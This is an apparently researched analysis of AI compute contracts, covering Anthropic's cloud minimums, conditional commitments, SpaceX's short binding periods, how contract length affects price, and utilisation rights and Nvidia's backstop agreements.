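If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, called a "true-up", subject to some adjustments and exceptions (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic can end its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier commits a material breach, meaning it breaks an important term, and doesn't fix the problem after a warning. Falling demand for Claude is therefore not a ground for leaving, and an ordinary outage probably wouldn't be either. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract for capacity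 that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

These three minimums add up to about $280 billion. Anthropic's total commitments, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure, were $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment. They rose to $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, the day before it priced its shares.

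The three clouds therefore account for only 31% of the $900.9 billion. Leases make up much of the rest, and some are just as firm. Anthropic owes Broadcom $161.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest, according to 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026). Neither company can cancel those leases unless the other defaults.

Anthropic also plans to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves this purchase out of the total because the cost depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and how the suppliers deploy it. The range that Forlini reported in October included this estimate, so it isn't directly comparable with the November totals.

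A minimum affects a buyer's behaviour only if the buyer's needs might fall below it. Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. The minimums may never constrain Anthropic if it keeps growing, but if its spending stayed at this level, they would take up most of it and leave little for other suppliers.

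### Commitments that depend on something else

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is less firm. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic describing these arrangements as subject to "either exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". The conditions include the supplier's ability to obtain money, buildings or regulatory approval. Anthropic's near-term payments are much firmer than its later ones, since these arrangements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion it expected to pay in the year to September 2027.

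Anthropic's contract with Nscale is the clearest case of a conditional commitment. In August, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $45 billion. The prospectus two months later put the figure at "up to" $44.6 billion, payable only as Nscale delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it. Nscale only has to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing, so it doesn't necessarily break the contract if every lender refuses.

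At the end of August, CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) described a deal for a Texas data centre that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, is developing. Anthropic later disclosed commitments to Lambda of $41.3 billion, of which $34.9 billion depended on Lambda securing the lease on its building by a deadline, which Lambda missed. According to ServerNews, either side may now end that part of the contract, but neither has given notice and Anthropic doesn't intend to.

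Each company now has, in effect, an option to leave. Anthropic could use it to ask for a lower price, and Lambda could look for a customer that would pay more. The contract still exists, and Anthropic may eventually pay the full $34.9 billion, but for now that figure is a forecast.

AMD, a rival to Nvidia in GPUs, has agreed to supply Anthropic with hardware from 2027. Anthropic expects to spend more than $20 billion if it buys all of it, subject to "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". A commitment that still depends on pricing terms may be little more binding than a letter of intent.

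Whether suppliers meet their conditions may depend on whether they can borrow. Musk wrote in October that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He sells capacity in competition with those companies, so he has an interest in making this claim, but bond yields offer some support for it. Patience noted in November that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, were yielding around 15%.

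Firm commitments probably total less than the $681.6 billion left after subtracting the $213.8 billion from the total, because the SpaceX contracts seem to be mostly in that remainder. The $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion that falls in the first year would cover only about six weeks of SpaceX's bills at the full rate, and neither side can give notice until 2027.

### OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft

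Outsiders know much less about two of OpenAI's largest contracts, because their cancellation terms are private. In September 2025, OpenAI valued its agreement with Oracle, for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, at more than $300 billion over five years. A month later, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. "Up to" may mean that the Oracle figure is a ceiling, and "contracted to buy" suggests that the Microsoft figure is a minimum, but the wording of an announcement is weak evidence for either.

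The suppliers' accounts are better evidence. Large US companies report their remaining performance obligations, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but the supplier hasn't yet earned (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Accounting rules exclude any period for which the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Companies also generally leave out usage above a contractual minimum. In the take-or-pay example, the supplier would report the $240 million minimum and leave out the other $60 million it hoped for.

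In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion of these obligations from its commercial customers, with about 45% (about $280 billion) from OpenAI, so it evidently treats the $250 billion as enforceable. Oracle's obligations rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. The increase is consistent with a firm OpenAI contract of the reported size, though it doesn't show how much came from OpenAI.

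Anthropic's investors know what would release it from its minimums. But OpenAI's contracts could allow exit on generous grounds, charge a large but affordable cancellation fee, or be as strict as Anthropic's, and the entry in the supplier's accounts could be the same in all three cases.

### Backlog and double counting

Suppliers often publish a "backlog" as well, and its definition varies. CoreWeave's "revenue backlog" includes its remaining performance obligations plus other revenue it expects from committed contracts. At the end of March 2025, its backlog was $25.9 billion, but its remaining performance obligations were $14.7 billion. The other $11.2 billion came from a new contract with OpenAI. Comparing CoreWeave's backlog with another company's remaining performance obligations would have made CoreWeave look much larger than it was.

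A backlog's value also depends on whether the customers can pay. Amazon reported a cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sean points out that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of it.

Adding up several companies' figures can also count the same computing capacity more than once. Suppose a developer agrees to pay a cloud company $10 billion. The cloud company rents the necessary chips from a neocloud for $8 billion, and the neocloud spends $4 billion on chips and $2 billion on a building lease. A reader who adds up the four reported contracts gets $24 billion, but they all relate to one cluster, and the developer's $10 billion pays for all of it.

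Chains like this are common. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, for example, and Lambda's Texas project would involve both Anthropic's contract and a lease on the building. OpenAI has described its $300 billion Oracle agreement as part of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project announced in January 2025, so adding the two figures would count the same sites twice.

Reports about the same two companies can also overlap. The $35 billion Lambda deal in CNA's report is part of the $41.3 billion that Anthropic later disclosed. Zinner cited an earlier report of a $200 billion commitment to Google over five years, but then found a minimum of $114.5 billion in the October prospectus. He couldn't establish whether the two figures covered the same agreements. A careful tally would therefore cover one layer of the chain, such as payments by developers, and list each contract once with its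 dates and latest amount.

### How binding is "binding"?

A firm commitment gives the supplier a legal claim to payment, but the buyer may still be unable to pay. Under US bankruptcy law, an insolvent company can reject a contract that neither side has finished performing. The supplier can then claim damages, but usually has to share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors.

Anthropic isn't close to this point. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of undrawn credit. It then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these sums are more than three times the $70.7 billion that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to the 10 November amendment.

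The later payments will be harder to afford. Anthropic projects $451.6 billion of payments before the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Some of the later payments are conditional and may never fall due, but Anthropic still has to grow a great deal to cover the rest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That may not be cautious enough if the forecast is poor.

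A supplier can be contractually bound to provide compute and still fail to deliver it. Microsoft told investors in October that some of its rented GPU capacity was running late. Anthropic can cancel any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver, but it would still be without the chips. Anthropic warns investors that if its partners can no longer get financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

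A shortage already affects its customers. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These limits included the allowances in customers' subscription plans, so a chip shortage doesn't explain all of them. Still, a developer in this position loses more when a data centre is late than it saves in rent.

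The parties can also change a contract whenever they both agree. Anthropic signed its current Google contract in March 2026 and amended it repeatedly through October, and its minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft have so far only increased. But when demand for gas fell in the 1980s, American pipeline companies owed producers billions of dollars for gas they hadn't taken, and they settled most of the claims for far less than the contracts required.

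Suppose that a developer still owes a supplier $40 billion in minimum payments but can afford only $25 billion. If the developer went bankrupt, the supplier would recover $10 billion from it and earn $8 billion by renting the chips to others. If a settlement let the developer keep the chips, the supplier would be better off accepting anything above $18 billion. The minimum still matters, because without it the developer could leave the contract and pay nothing. Instead it has to negotiate, and the amount it pays depends on how badly each side would do without an agreement.

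### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it has not yet recognized. It expected to pay its suppliers more than six times that amount in the year from October.

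This mismatch has helped Anthropic while its revenue has grown. In the first half of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue. A year later they cost 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the bills for capacity it had already ordered.

A fixed compute bill also magnifies the effect of a fall in revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left after paying for compute and infrastructure. If revenue had been 20% lower and the compute bill had stayed the same, it would have had $3.7 billion left, a fall of nearly half.

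Anthropic can reduce its risk from low demand through its contracts with customers or with compute suppliers. It has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, in return for cheaper use of its models. These take-or-pay terms pass part of the risk to the customers. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was for short-term capacity, which costs more but can be given up sooner. Anthropic intends to replace this with long-term capacity as its own sites open. Its cost per unit of compute should then fall, but it will be able to cut a smaller share of its bill when a customer leaves.

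## How long contracts bind, and what length does to the price

A compute contract may let the buyer stop paying years before its end date. The contract's stated term is the length written in it. Its binding period is how long a party must stay if it gives notice on the first permitted date. If a developer rents a cluster for three years but can give 90 days' notice once three months have passed, the stated term is 36 months and the binding period is about six.

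A contract's binding period can differ between the buyer, which must keep paying, and the supplier, which must keep delivering. By late July 2026, Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments in support of AI cloud companies. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors those companies can stop supplying it and sell to customers who pay more.

A buyer with several contracts needs an average, and it should give more weight to the contracts that cost more:

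*payment-weighted binding period = (m₁b₁ + m₂b₂ + …) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + …)*

Here *m* is the monthly payment under each contract and *b* is the number of months before the buyer could leave. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a month under a contract that binds it for 60 months and $30 million a month under one it can leave after four months. The simple average is 32 months, but the weighted average is 18, because the developer could stop paying three quarters of its monthly bill after four months.

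The sum on top, $720 million in this example, is what the developer would still owe if it gave notice on all its contracts as early as possible, including any exit fees. A conditional commitment adds nothing until its condition is met.

Companies seldom disclose enough to calculate how long their contracts bind customers. CoreWeave told investors in its March 2025 prospectus that its committed contracts had a weighted average length of about four years. That figure averages the stated terms, so it equals the binding period only if customers cannot exit early.

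### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described as a three-year commitment. In the first version of SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), either party could leave on 90 days' notice. An amended version, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, allowed that notice only after the first three months. The first version would have bound Anthropic for three months and at most $3.75 billion, while the amended version bound it for six months and at most $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the nearly $45 billion Bloomberg reported. Both amounts are maximums because Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June.

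Musk called the arrangement "a 180 day lease", which fits the second wording. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. The next day, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contracts in full, as companies must when their business substantially depends on a contract. SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on Anthropic, since either side could leave and other customers would readily take the chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

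By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had changed the terms. Anthropic disclosed that it would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The non-cancelable period ends in January 2027 for one of the two agreements and in March for the other. After that, either party can cancel with 90 days' notice.

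Anthropic didn't disclose the exact days or how much of the $3.1 billion belongs to each agreement. If each period ends on the first day of its month, Anthropic could be out of one agreement on 1 April and the other on 30 May. Even if nearly all the money were in the second agreement, the most it would have to pay from December is

*6 months × $3.1 billion = $18.6 billion*

If the periods end on the last day of the month, the exit dates move to 1 May and 29 June, and the maximum rises to seven months, or $21.7 billion. If the agreements cost the same, the average binding period, weighted by payment, is five months with the early dates and six with the late ones.

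Even the stated term is unclear. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $93 billion from December through May 2029. The seven months before December, at somewhere between the old rate and the new one, would bring the total to between $102 billion and $115 billion. Either the contracts now end later in 2029, or "up to" means that Anthropic may pay less than the stated maximum.

Google's contract with SpaceX has the same kind of exit clause. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, but after 31 December 2026 either side may end the contract with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that this committed Google to six months of payments, or about $5.5 billion. According to Virginia Business, even that commitment depended on SpaceX delivering the GPUs by 30 September. If SpaceX missed the deadline, Google could leave after a one-month grace period or take fewer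 GPUs for a proportionately lower fee.

| Contract | Stated term | Buyer's binding period | Total over the stated term | Most the buyer must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first prospectus | About 36 months | 3 months | About $45 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Anthropic, amended prospectus | About 36 months | 6 months | About $45 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Google | 33 months | 6 months | $30.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
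| Anthropic, October terms, counted from December | 30 months or more | At most 6 to 7 months | Up to $120.5 billion, including earlier payments | $18.6–21.7 billion |

These exits affect estimates of how long a developer is committed. Anthropic's Broadcom leases total $161.2 billion over five years, an average of $2.7 billion a month. If they had all begun in December, and Anthropic had six months left with SpaceX, its contracts with the two suppliers would bind it for an average of 31 months, weighted by monthly payment. The average would be 44 months using the contracts' stated terms, under which SpaceX's ends in May 2029.

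The same exit doesn't mean the same price. Google pays about $11.50 per GPU-hour, and Anthropic's original rate was less than half of that:

*$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27 per GPU-hour*

### Why companies sign long contracts

Hold-up is one reason for long contracts. Paul Joskow tested this in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), using 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities that were in force in 1979. Some power plants stand right beside a mine, and once both exist, neither has a convenient alternative to the other. Joskow found that contracts for such plants ran more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones. Contracts also ran longer if they covered larger annual quantities or were in the West, where utilities had fewer alternative mines and transport routes than in the East.

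If the risk of hold-up determines contract length, AI contracts should be longest where equipment would be hardest to reuse, such as a gas plant built for one campus. Contracts for ordinary Nvidia GPUs should be short, since any developer can use them. SpaceX's six-month commitments fit this prediction, as do Anthropic's firm multi-year minimums with Google and Amazon, which supply chips of their own design. But hold-up alone doesn't explain Microsoft's five-year commitment to Nvidia GPUs owned by IREN, a former bitcoin-mining company that now rents out AI chips.

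A long contract also makes both sides less flexible. *Mitigating Contractual Hazards* (1988), by Keith Crocker and Scott Masten, examined this in natural-gas contracts. Signing for longer saves the parties from bargaining again, but it may leave them stuck with terms that no longer suit them. Gas contracts became shorter after the 1973 oil embargo made the market harder to predict. They were also shorter where price regulation had distorted the minimum purchases they required, because a bad obligation does more damage the longer it lasts.

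AI developers face at least as much uncertainty about their future needs as gas pipeline companies did, so the theory predicts short contracts, or long ones that can be adjusted. For example, a buyer that can resell spare capacity can safely sign for longer. SpaceX and Anthropic instead agreed that either could end the contract, which also lets SpaceX take back the chips if it needs them for its own models.

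Lenders, by contrast, favor long contracts. A bank lending for five years wants the borrower to have five years of revenue from a customer that can pay. Cape Fear Advisors report that IREN pays about 7.1%, including fees, on the $3.6 billion it borrowed for the Microsoft contract. It pays 9.0% on $2.4 billion for projects whose customers have no investment-grade credit rating. Neoclouds are therefore likely to insist on contracts about as long as their loans. SpaceX can accept shorter ones because it has other income. Its Connectivity business, mainly the satellite internet service Starlink, made an operating profit of nearly $1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

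Finally, chips lose value as better ones arrive. The owner wants to recover its money before that happens, and the buyer doesn't want to be paying for an obsolete chip. This affects price as well as length. Suppose a megawatt of data-centre capacity costs $45 million, and the owner has to recover that in five years. Leaving aside interest and running costs, a five-year contract at a flat price has to bring in $9 million a year. If the owner instead signs a new one-year contract every year, and rental prices fall by 30% each time, the first contract has to cost

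*P × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.24) = $45 million, so P = $16.2 million*

The one-year customer pays 80% more than the five-year customer in the first year, although the owner collects the same total either way. Because chips lose value, we would expect short contracts to be expensive early in a chip's life and few leases to run much longer than five years.

### What compute costs at each length

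Prices fall as contracts get longer. The table gives the price of one megawatt of capacity for a year, mostly from disclosures that Cape Fear Advisors collected.

| Length | Price per megawatt-year | Contract | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts signed in the third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave's September investor presentation |
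| About 6 months binding | $22–50 million | SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google | The bank HSBC's estimate; SpaceX filed the terms |
| 3 years | Over $20 million | IREN's recent contracts | IREN's August results release |
| 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | Nvidia's contract with IREN | Calculated from the value and capacity that IREN filed |
| 5 years or more | $13.45 million on average | Nscale's contracts | Cape Fear Advisors' own analysis of Nscale |
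| 5 years | $9.7 million | Microsoft's contract with IREN | Calculated from the value and capacity that IREN filed |

CoreWeave and IREN published the prices for the shorter contracts. The filings give the value and capacity of Microsoft's contract, which work out to $48.3 million per megawatt over five years, or about $9.7 million a year. 22V Research (2026), an investment-research firm, puts recent Nscale and Lambda deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million, within the five-year range.

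The contract lengths in the table are reliable for some contracts and uncertain for others. Microsoft's standard purchasing terms let it cancel without a reason, but its agreement with IREN excludes this clause, so the five years are binding. For CoreWeave, Nscale, Nvidia and IREN's three-year customers, the table uses the stated term because the exit terms aren't known.

In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a figure of $40 billion a year for the revenue from a gigawatt of AI infrastructure. That figure assumes the prices customers pay when they commit for a few months. A supplier that needs a five-year contract to get its loan would earn between a quarter and a half of that amount.

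Microsoft will pay IREN $48.3 million per megawatt over the contract, little more than the $43 million to $45 million IREN is spending on the data centre and chips. IREN must also cover power, staff and interest, so much of its return depends on what it can earn from the site after the contract ends. HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year, and attributes their higher price partly to shorter contracts. A company like Microsoft can therefore profit by buying capacity on multi-year contracts and reselling it for months at a time.

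### Does length cause the gap?

CoreWeave's rate for a few months is about four times the rate Microsoft pays for five years. Falling chip values alone can't explain that gap. In the $45 million example, rental prices would have to fall by more than 80% a year for the first one-year contract to cost four times the five-year rate. The contracts also differ in several ways besides length.

The IREN prices are per megawatt of IT power. CoreWeave measures the power "required to service clusters", which could mean IT power or whole-site power. If it means IT power, the gap between the prices is unchanged. If it means whole-site power, the gap is wider, because at IREN's ratio of 1.6 site megawatts for each IT megawatt, CoreWeave's price is $64 million per IT megawatt, or 6.6 times Microsoft's.

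**Dates.** Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025, before much of the recent rise in prices. Epoch AI had reported an increase of about 30% in GPU rental prices by May 2026, and CoreWeave told investors of another increase of about 25% in July. If both applied to five-year contracts signed since Microsoft's, its price would now be

*$9.7 million × 1.30 × 1.25 = $15.8 million*

CoreWeave's short contracts would then cost two and a half times as much. This correction is probably too large, because the price of a five-year contract also depends on what the parties expect to happen after the shortage.

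The type of chip could greatly affect the price. A megawatt of GB200s does about 1.8 times as many operations as a megawatt of H100s. In SpaceX's two contracts, Google's price per GPU-hour is more than twice Anthropic's, even though either side can leave either contract on 90 days' notice.

IREN's riskier customers raise its borrowing cost by 1.9 percentage points. On a build cost of $45 million per megawatt, that adds less than $0.9 million a year, a small part of the gap of more than $10 million between Microsoft's price and the price in IREN's three-year contracts. Suppliers may also charge weak customers extra for the risk that they stop paying, but they can reduce that risk by collecting more in advance. On its recent contracts, IREN collects 45% to 55% of the GPUs' cost in advance, compared with about a third from Microsoft.

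Nvidia and Microsoft both signed five-year contracts with IREN, but Nvidia pays nearly twice as much per megawatt. Some of the difference may pay for rights that IREN gave Nvidia over up to 30 million of its shares, valued at $793.4 million, in connection with the supply of GPUs. If Nvidia's contract price included the full value of those rights, the compute itself would cost about $14 million per megawatt-year, still much more than Microsoft pays.

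Nvidia's five-year price is also close to IREN's three-year price of just over $20 million, so the price difference between three-year and five-year contracts may be small. Most of the price gap is between contracts of a few months and contracts of several years. A customer that buys for a few months usually wants machines that are already running, and in a shortage it pays for immediate delivery as well as for the freedom to leave.

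In one exception to this pattern, a CoreWeave customer renewed its contract for some A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, for three years at about the price of CoreWeave's usual one-year contracts. If the two sides had expected rental prices to fall by 30% a year, a flat three-year price should have been about 27% lower than the one-year price. They may have expected A100 prices to hold up, or the customer may have had too few alternatives to insist on a discount.

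Anthropic's purchases are better evidence that contract length affects price, because the company buys short-term and multi-year compute at the same time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". This compares prices paid by the same buyer for compute it describes as comparable. But Anthropic didn't say how much more it paid, and it had a reason to stress the difference because it was explaining a loss to investors.

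If short-term compute cost *k* times as much as long-term compute, Anthropic could have saved *$5.0 billion × (1 − 1/k)* by buying all of it on long contracts. A premium of only 13% (*k* = 1.13) would account for the whole $567 million operating loss. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the saving would have been $2.5 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the previous one.

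Some or all of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX. In the same quarter, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion from a customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The companies haven't linked the two figures. If both figures refer to the same payments, Anthropic treats contracts that run into 2029 as short-term.

Published contracts show that buyers pay a good deal more for a commitment of a few months than for a longer one, but not how much of the difference comes from length. A supplier could isolate the effect of length by quoting one customer prices for the same chips on the same day for terms of six months, three years and five years.

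### Twenty-year buildings and five-year chips

A data centre combines assets and contracts that last for very different lengths of time.

| Layer | Usual length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | 15 to 20 years | Anthropic's 20-year lease from TeraWulf; CoreWeave's leases of about 15 years from the landlord Applied Digital |
| Chips | About 5 years | Anthropic's leases with Broadcom |
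| Capacity contract | 5 years or less | CoreWeave's average of about four years; SpaceX's binding period of about six months |

Some of the largest capacity contracts last longer, including Anthropic's ten-year minimum commitment to Amazon. But a neocloud with a 15-year building lease and four-year customer contracts has customers under contract for only about a quarter of the lease. It needs to renew or replace those contracts about three times, and buy new chips about twice, before the lease ends.

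The building is the cheaper part each year but can be the larger commitment. 22V Research put the price of a powered building at about $2 million per megawatt-year. IREN's GPUs for Microsoft cost $29 million per megawatt, or $5.8 million a year over five years. At those prices, a developer that wants 100 megawatts faces these commitments:

| | Cost per year | Length | Total commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
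| Building | $200 million | 20 years | $4.0 billion |
| One generation of chips | $580 million | 5 years | $2.9 billion |
| Both | $780 million at first | | $6.9 billion |

With only the building, the developer has a binding period of 20 years. Adding the chips cuts the weighted average to

*$6.9 billion ÷ $780 million a year = 8.8 years*

although it now owes $2.9 billion more. A shorter average can therefore go with a larger obligation, so the binding period is useful only alongside the sum that the buyer can't avoid.

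The developer can also sign a contract for the building now and for the chips later, as Anthropic plans to do at the sites it leases directly.

Suppose the 100-megawatt building will open in two years. By then, a new chip might do 50% more work for the same power and the same price per megawatt. A developer that waited to buy chips would get 50% more compute for its $2.9 billion, or the compute it originally wanted for about $1.9 billion. If demand for its models had collapsed by then, it could avoid spending the $2.9 billion on chips, but it would still owe $200 million a year for an empty building unless it found another tenant.

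Waiting is also risky, because the chips might be sold out or more expensive when the building is ready. The strategy makes sense when powered buildings are harder to get than chips. If chips were scarcer, the developer should order them first and then look for somewhere to put them.

Anthropic could also run short of capacity before its new sites open. SpaceX can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf's building won't be ready until late 2027. AMD is due to supply a first gigawatt of capacity in the first half of that year, but the purchase still depends on price and financing. Most of Anthropic's other conditional capacity will probably arrive later, since little of the payment for it is due before October 2027. If SpaceX wanted its chips back in the spring, Anthropic would lose capacity costing $3.1 billion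 a month before much of the replacement had arrived.

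## What a buyer may do with capacity it has paid for

SpaceX can take its chips back, which limits what Anthropic has bought. A contract can also limit who may use the chips, for what purpose, and whether the buyer may rent them to somebody else. Utilisation rights are the buyer's contractual rights on all these points. Two customers can pay the same price for the same GPUs over the same five years and have quite different utilisation rights.

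### What is in the bundle

Anthropic has dedicated capacity at SpaceX's sites, so no other customer's work runs on those chips. Most cloud customers, by contrast, draw on a shared pool. When Amazon's pool runs out of a type of machine, a customer who requests one gets an "InsufficientInstanceCapacity" error and has to try again later or elsewhere.

In a shortage, a customer's priority determines whether it gets machines. Customers can pay Amazon to hold machines for them, whether or not they run anything. Those who rent spare machines at the lower, interruptible rate have the lowest priority. Amazon gives them two minutes' notice before it takes a machine away, and Google gives about 30 seconds.

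Most contracts also restrict what buyers may use the capacity for and who may use it. Google's standard cloud terms forbid customers "to engage in cryptocurrency mining without Google's prior written approval". Negotiated contracts may allow fewer uses. IREN's filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, describes Nvidia's five-year contract as support for Nvidia's "internal AI and research workloads". If the contract limits Nvidia to those uses, Nvidia can't use the chips to serve outside customers.

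An AI developer particularly needs to be able to switch chips between training models and serving them. It can usually do this on a cluster it rents for itself, if the network is fast enough for the thousands of chips used in training to exchange results constantly. When a cloud company sells access to the developer's models through the cloud company's own service, the developer often can't switch the chips to training. A developer may accept this restriction to reach the cloud company's customers. Epoch AI estimates that such services brought in roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025.

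Standard terms usually prohibit resale. Under Google's terms, a customer may not "sell, resell, sublicense, transfer, or distribute" its services. Suppliers have good reason to prohibit resale, because a customer with a large discount could undercut the supplier's own prices, and the supplier would no longer know who was using its machines.

Suppliers also keep rights to recall, substitute or suspend capacity. SpaceX can recall its chips with 90 days' notice after the initial period. Amazon's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for reasons such as a security risk or an unpaid bill, and the customer still owes any charges that accrue during the suspension. Amazon can also change its services, but promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function. Substitution matters most when a contract gives the number of chips but not their type, as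 in the public terms of Google's contract with SpaceX. If the full contract didn't specify the type either, SpaceX could supply older chips, though Google is unlikely to have agreed to that at the price it pays.

Finally, the contract should specify what happens when the machines fail. Meta's commitment to pay CoreWeave about $21 billion, signed in March 2026, depends on CoreWeave meeting delivery and availability requirements. Amazon's standard remedy is a credit against future bills. The credit is 10% of a machine's monthly charge if the machine was available less than 99.5% of the time, 30% if below 99%, and 100% if below 95%. A customer that pays $10 million a month for machines that were each down for 15 hours would get a $3 million credit. That is much more than the rent for the lost hours, but it may be far less than the customer lost in sales.

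Service credits are also poorly suited to training, because one broken chip can stop thousands of others. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Each machine could meet its availability target even if the cluster were interrupted this often.

### Legal limits on who may use the chips

A use of computing capacity that the buyer's contract allows can still be illegal. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier export controls mainly governed where the chips went, so a Chinese developer that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. Under the new rule, the need for a licence also depends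 on who uses the computing power.

This makes resale riskier even for buyers that have no business in China. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents 20,000 GPUs to a European developer, which sublets most of them to a Chinese company. The chips may need a licence, even though the cloud company never dealt with the Chinese user. The cloud company will therefore want to approve every subtenant or forbid subletting. Marketplaces that divide a cluster among many short-term customers have a harder problem, because they may have to add up several small rentals to know whether the total is significant.

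### Nvidia's promise to buy what CoreWeave can't sell

In most capacity contracts the buyer wants to use the chips, but Nvidia has signed some under which it would often prefer that somebody else use them. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a contract that runs through 2032 and requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused. Nvidia also sells chips to CoreWeave and owns some of its shares.

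CoreWeave has in effect bought a put option, which is a right to sell something at an agreed price. Suppose Nvidia has agreed to pay $12 million per megawatt-year. (The real price isn't public.)

| Best offer from another customer | Whom CoreWeave sells to | CoreWeave receives | What Nvidia pays above the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 million | The other customer | $16 million | Nothing, as it buys no capacity |
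| $8 million | Nvidia | $12 million | $4 million |
| None | Nvidia | $12 million | $12 million, less whatever the capacity is worth to its own researchers |

The middle row assumes that CoreWeave may turn down a low offer and treat the capacity as unused. Nvidia would have wanted a clause to prevent this.

Nvidia said the agreement guarantees that AI computing capacity will be in place when needed. That makes sense for the industry as a whole, because a company with a guaranteed buyer can build before it has found customers. It is less true for Nvidia, because other customers come first. Nvidia gets the capacity when it is plentiful but may get none in a shortage, when it would be worth most.

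The contract covers a modest part of CoreWeave's business. If Nvidia's payments are limited to $6.3 billion and spread evenly over about seven years, Nvidia would pay at most $0.9 billion a year. At the five-year prices in IREN's contracts, $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt-year, that would buy 48 to 93 megawatts, or 6% to 11% of CoreWeave's 850 active megawatts. The contract would help CoreWeave through a brief gap between customers but not a collapse in demand.

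### Nvidia's wider backstops

Under Nvidia's $36 billion of commitments to AI clouds, Nvidia starts as the customer, but the clouds may replace it with one that pays more. According to Nvidia (2026), the commitment shrinks as other customers, or its own researchers, use the capacity. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of what the other customers pay.

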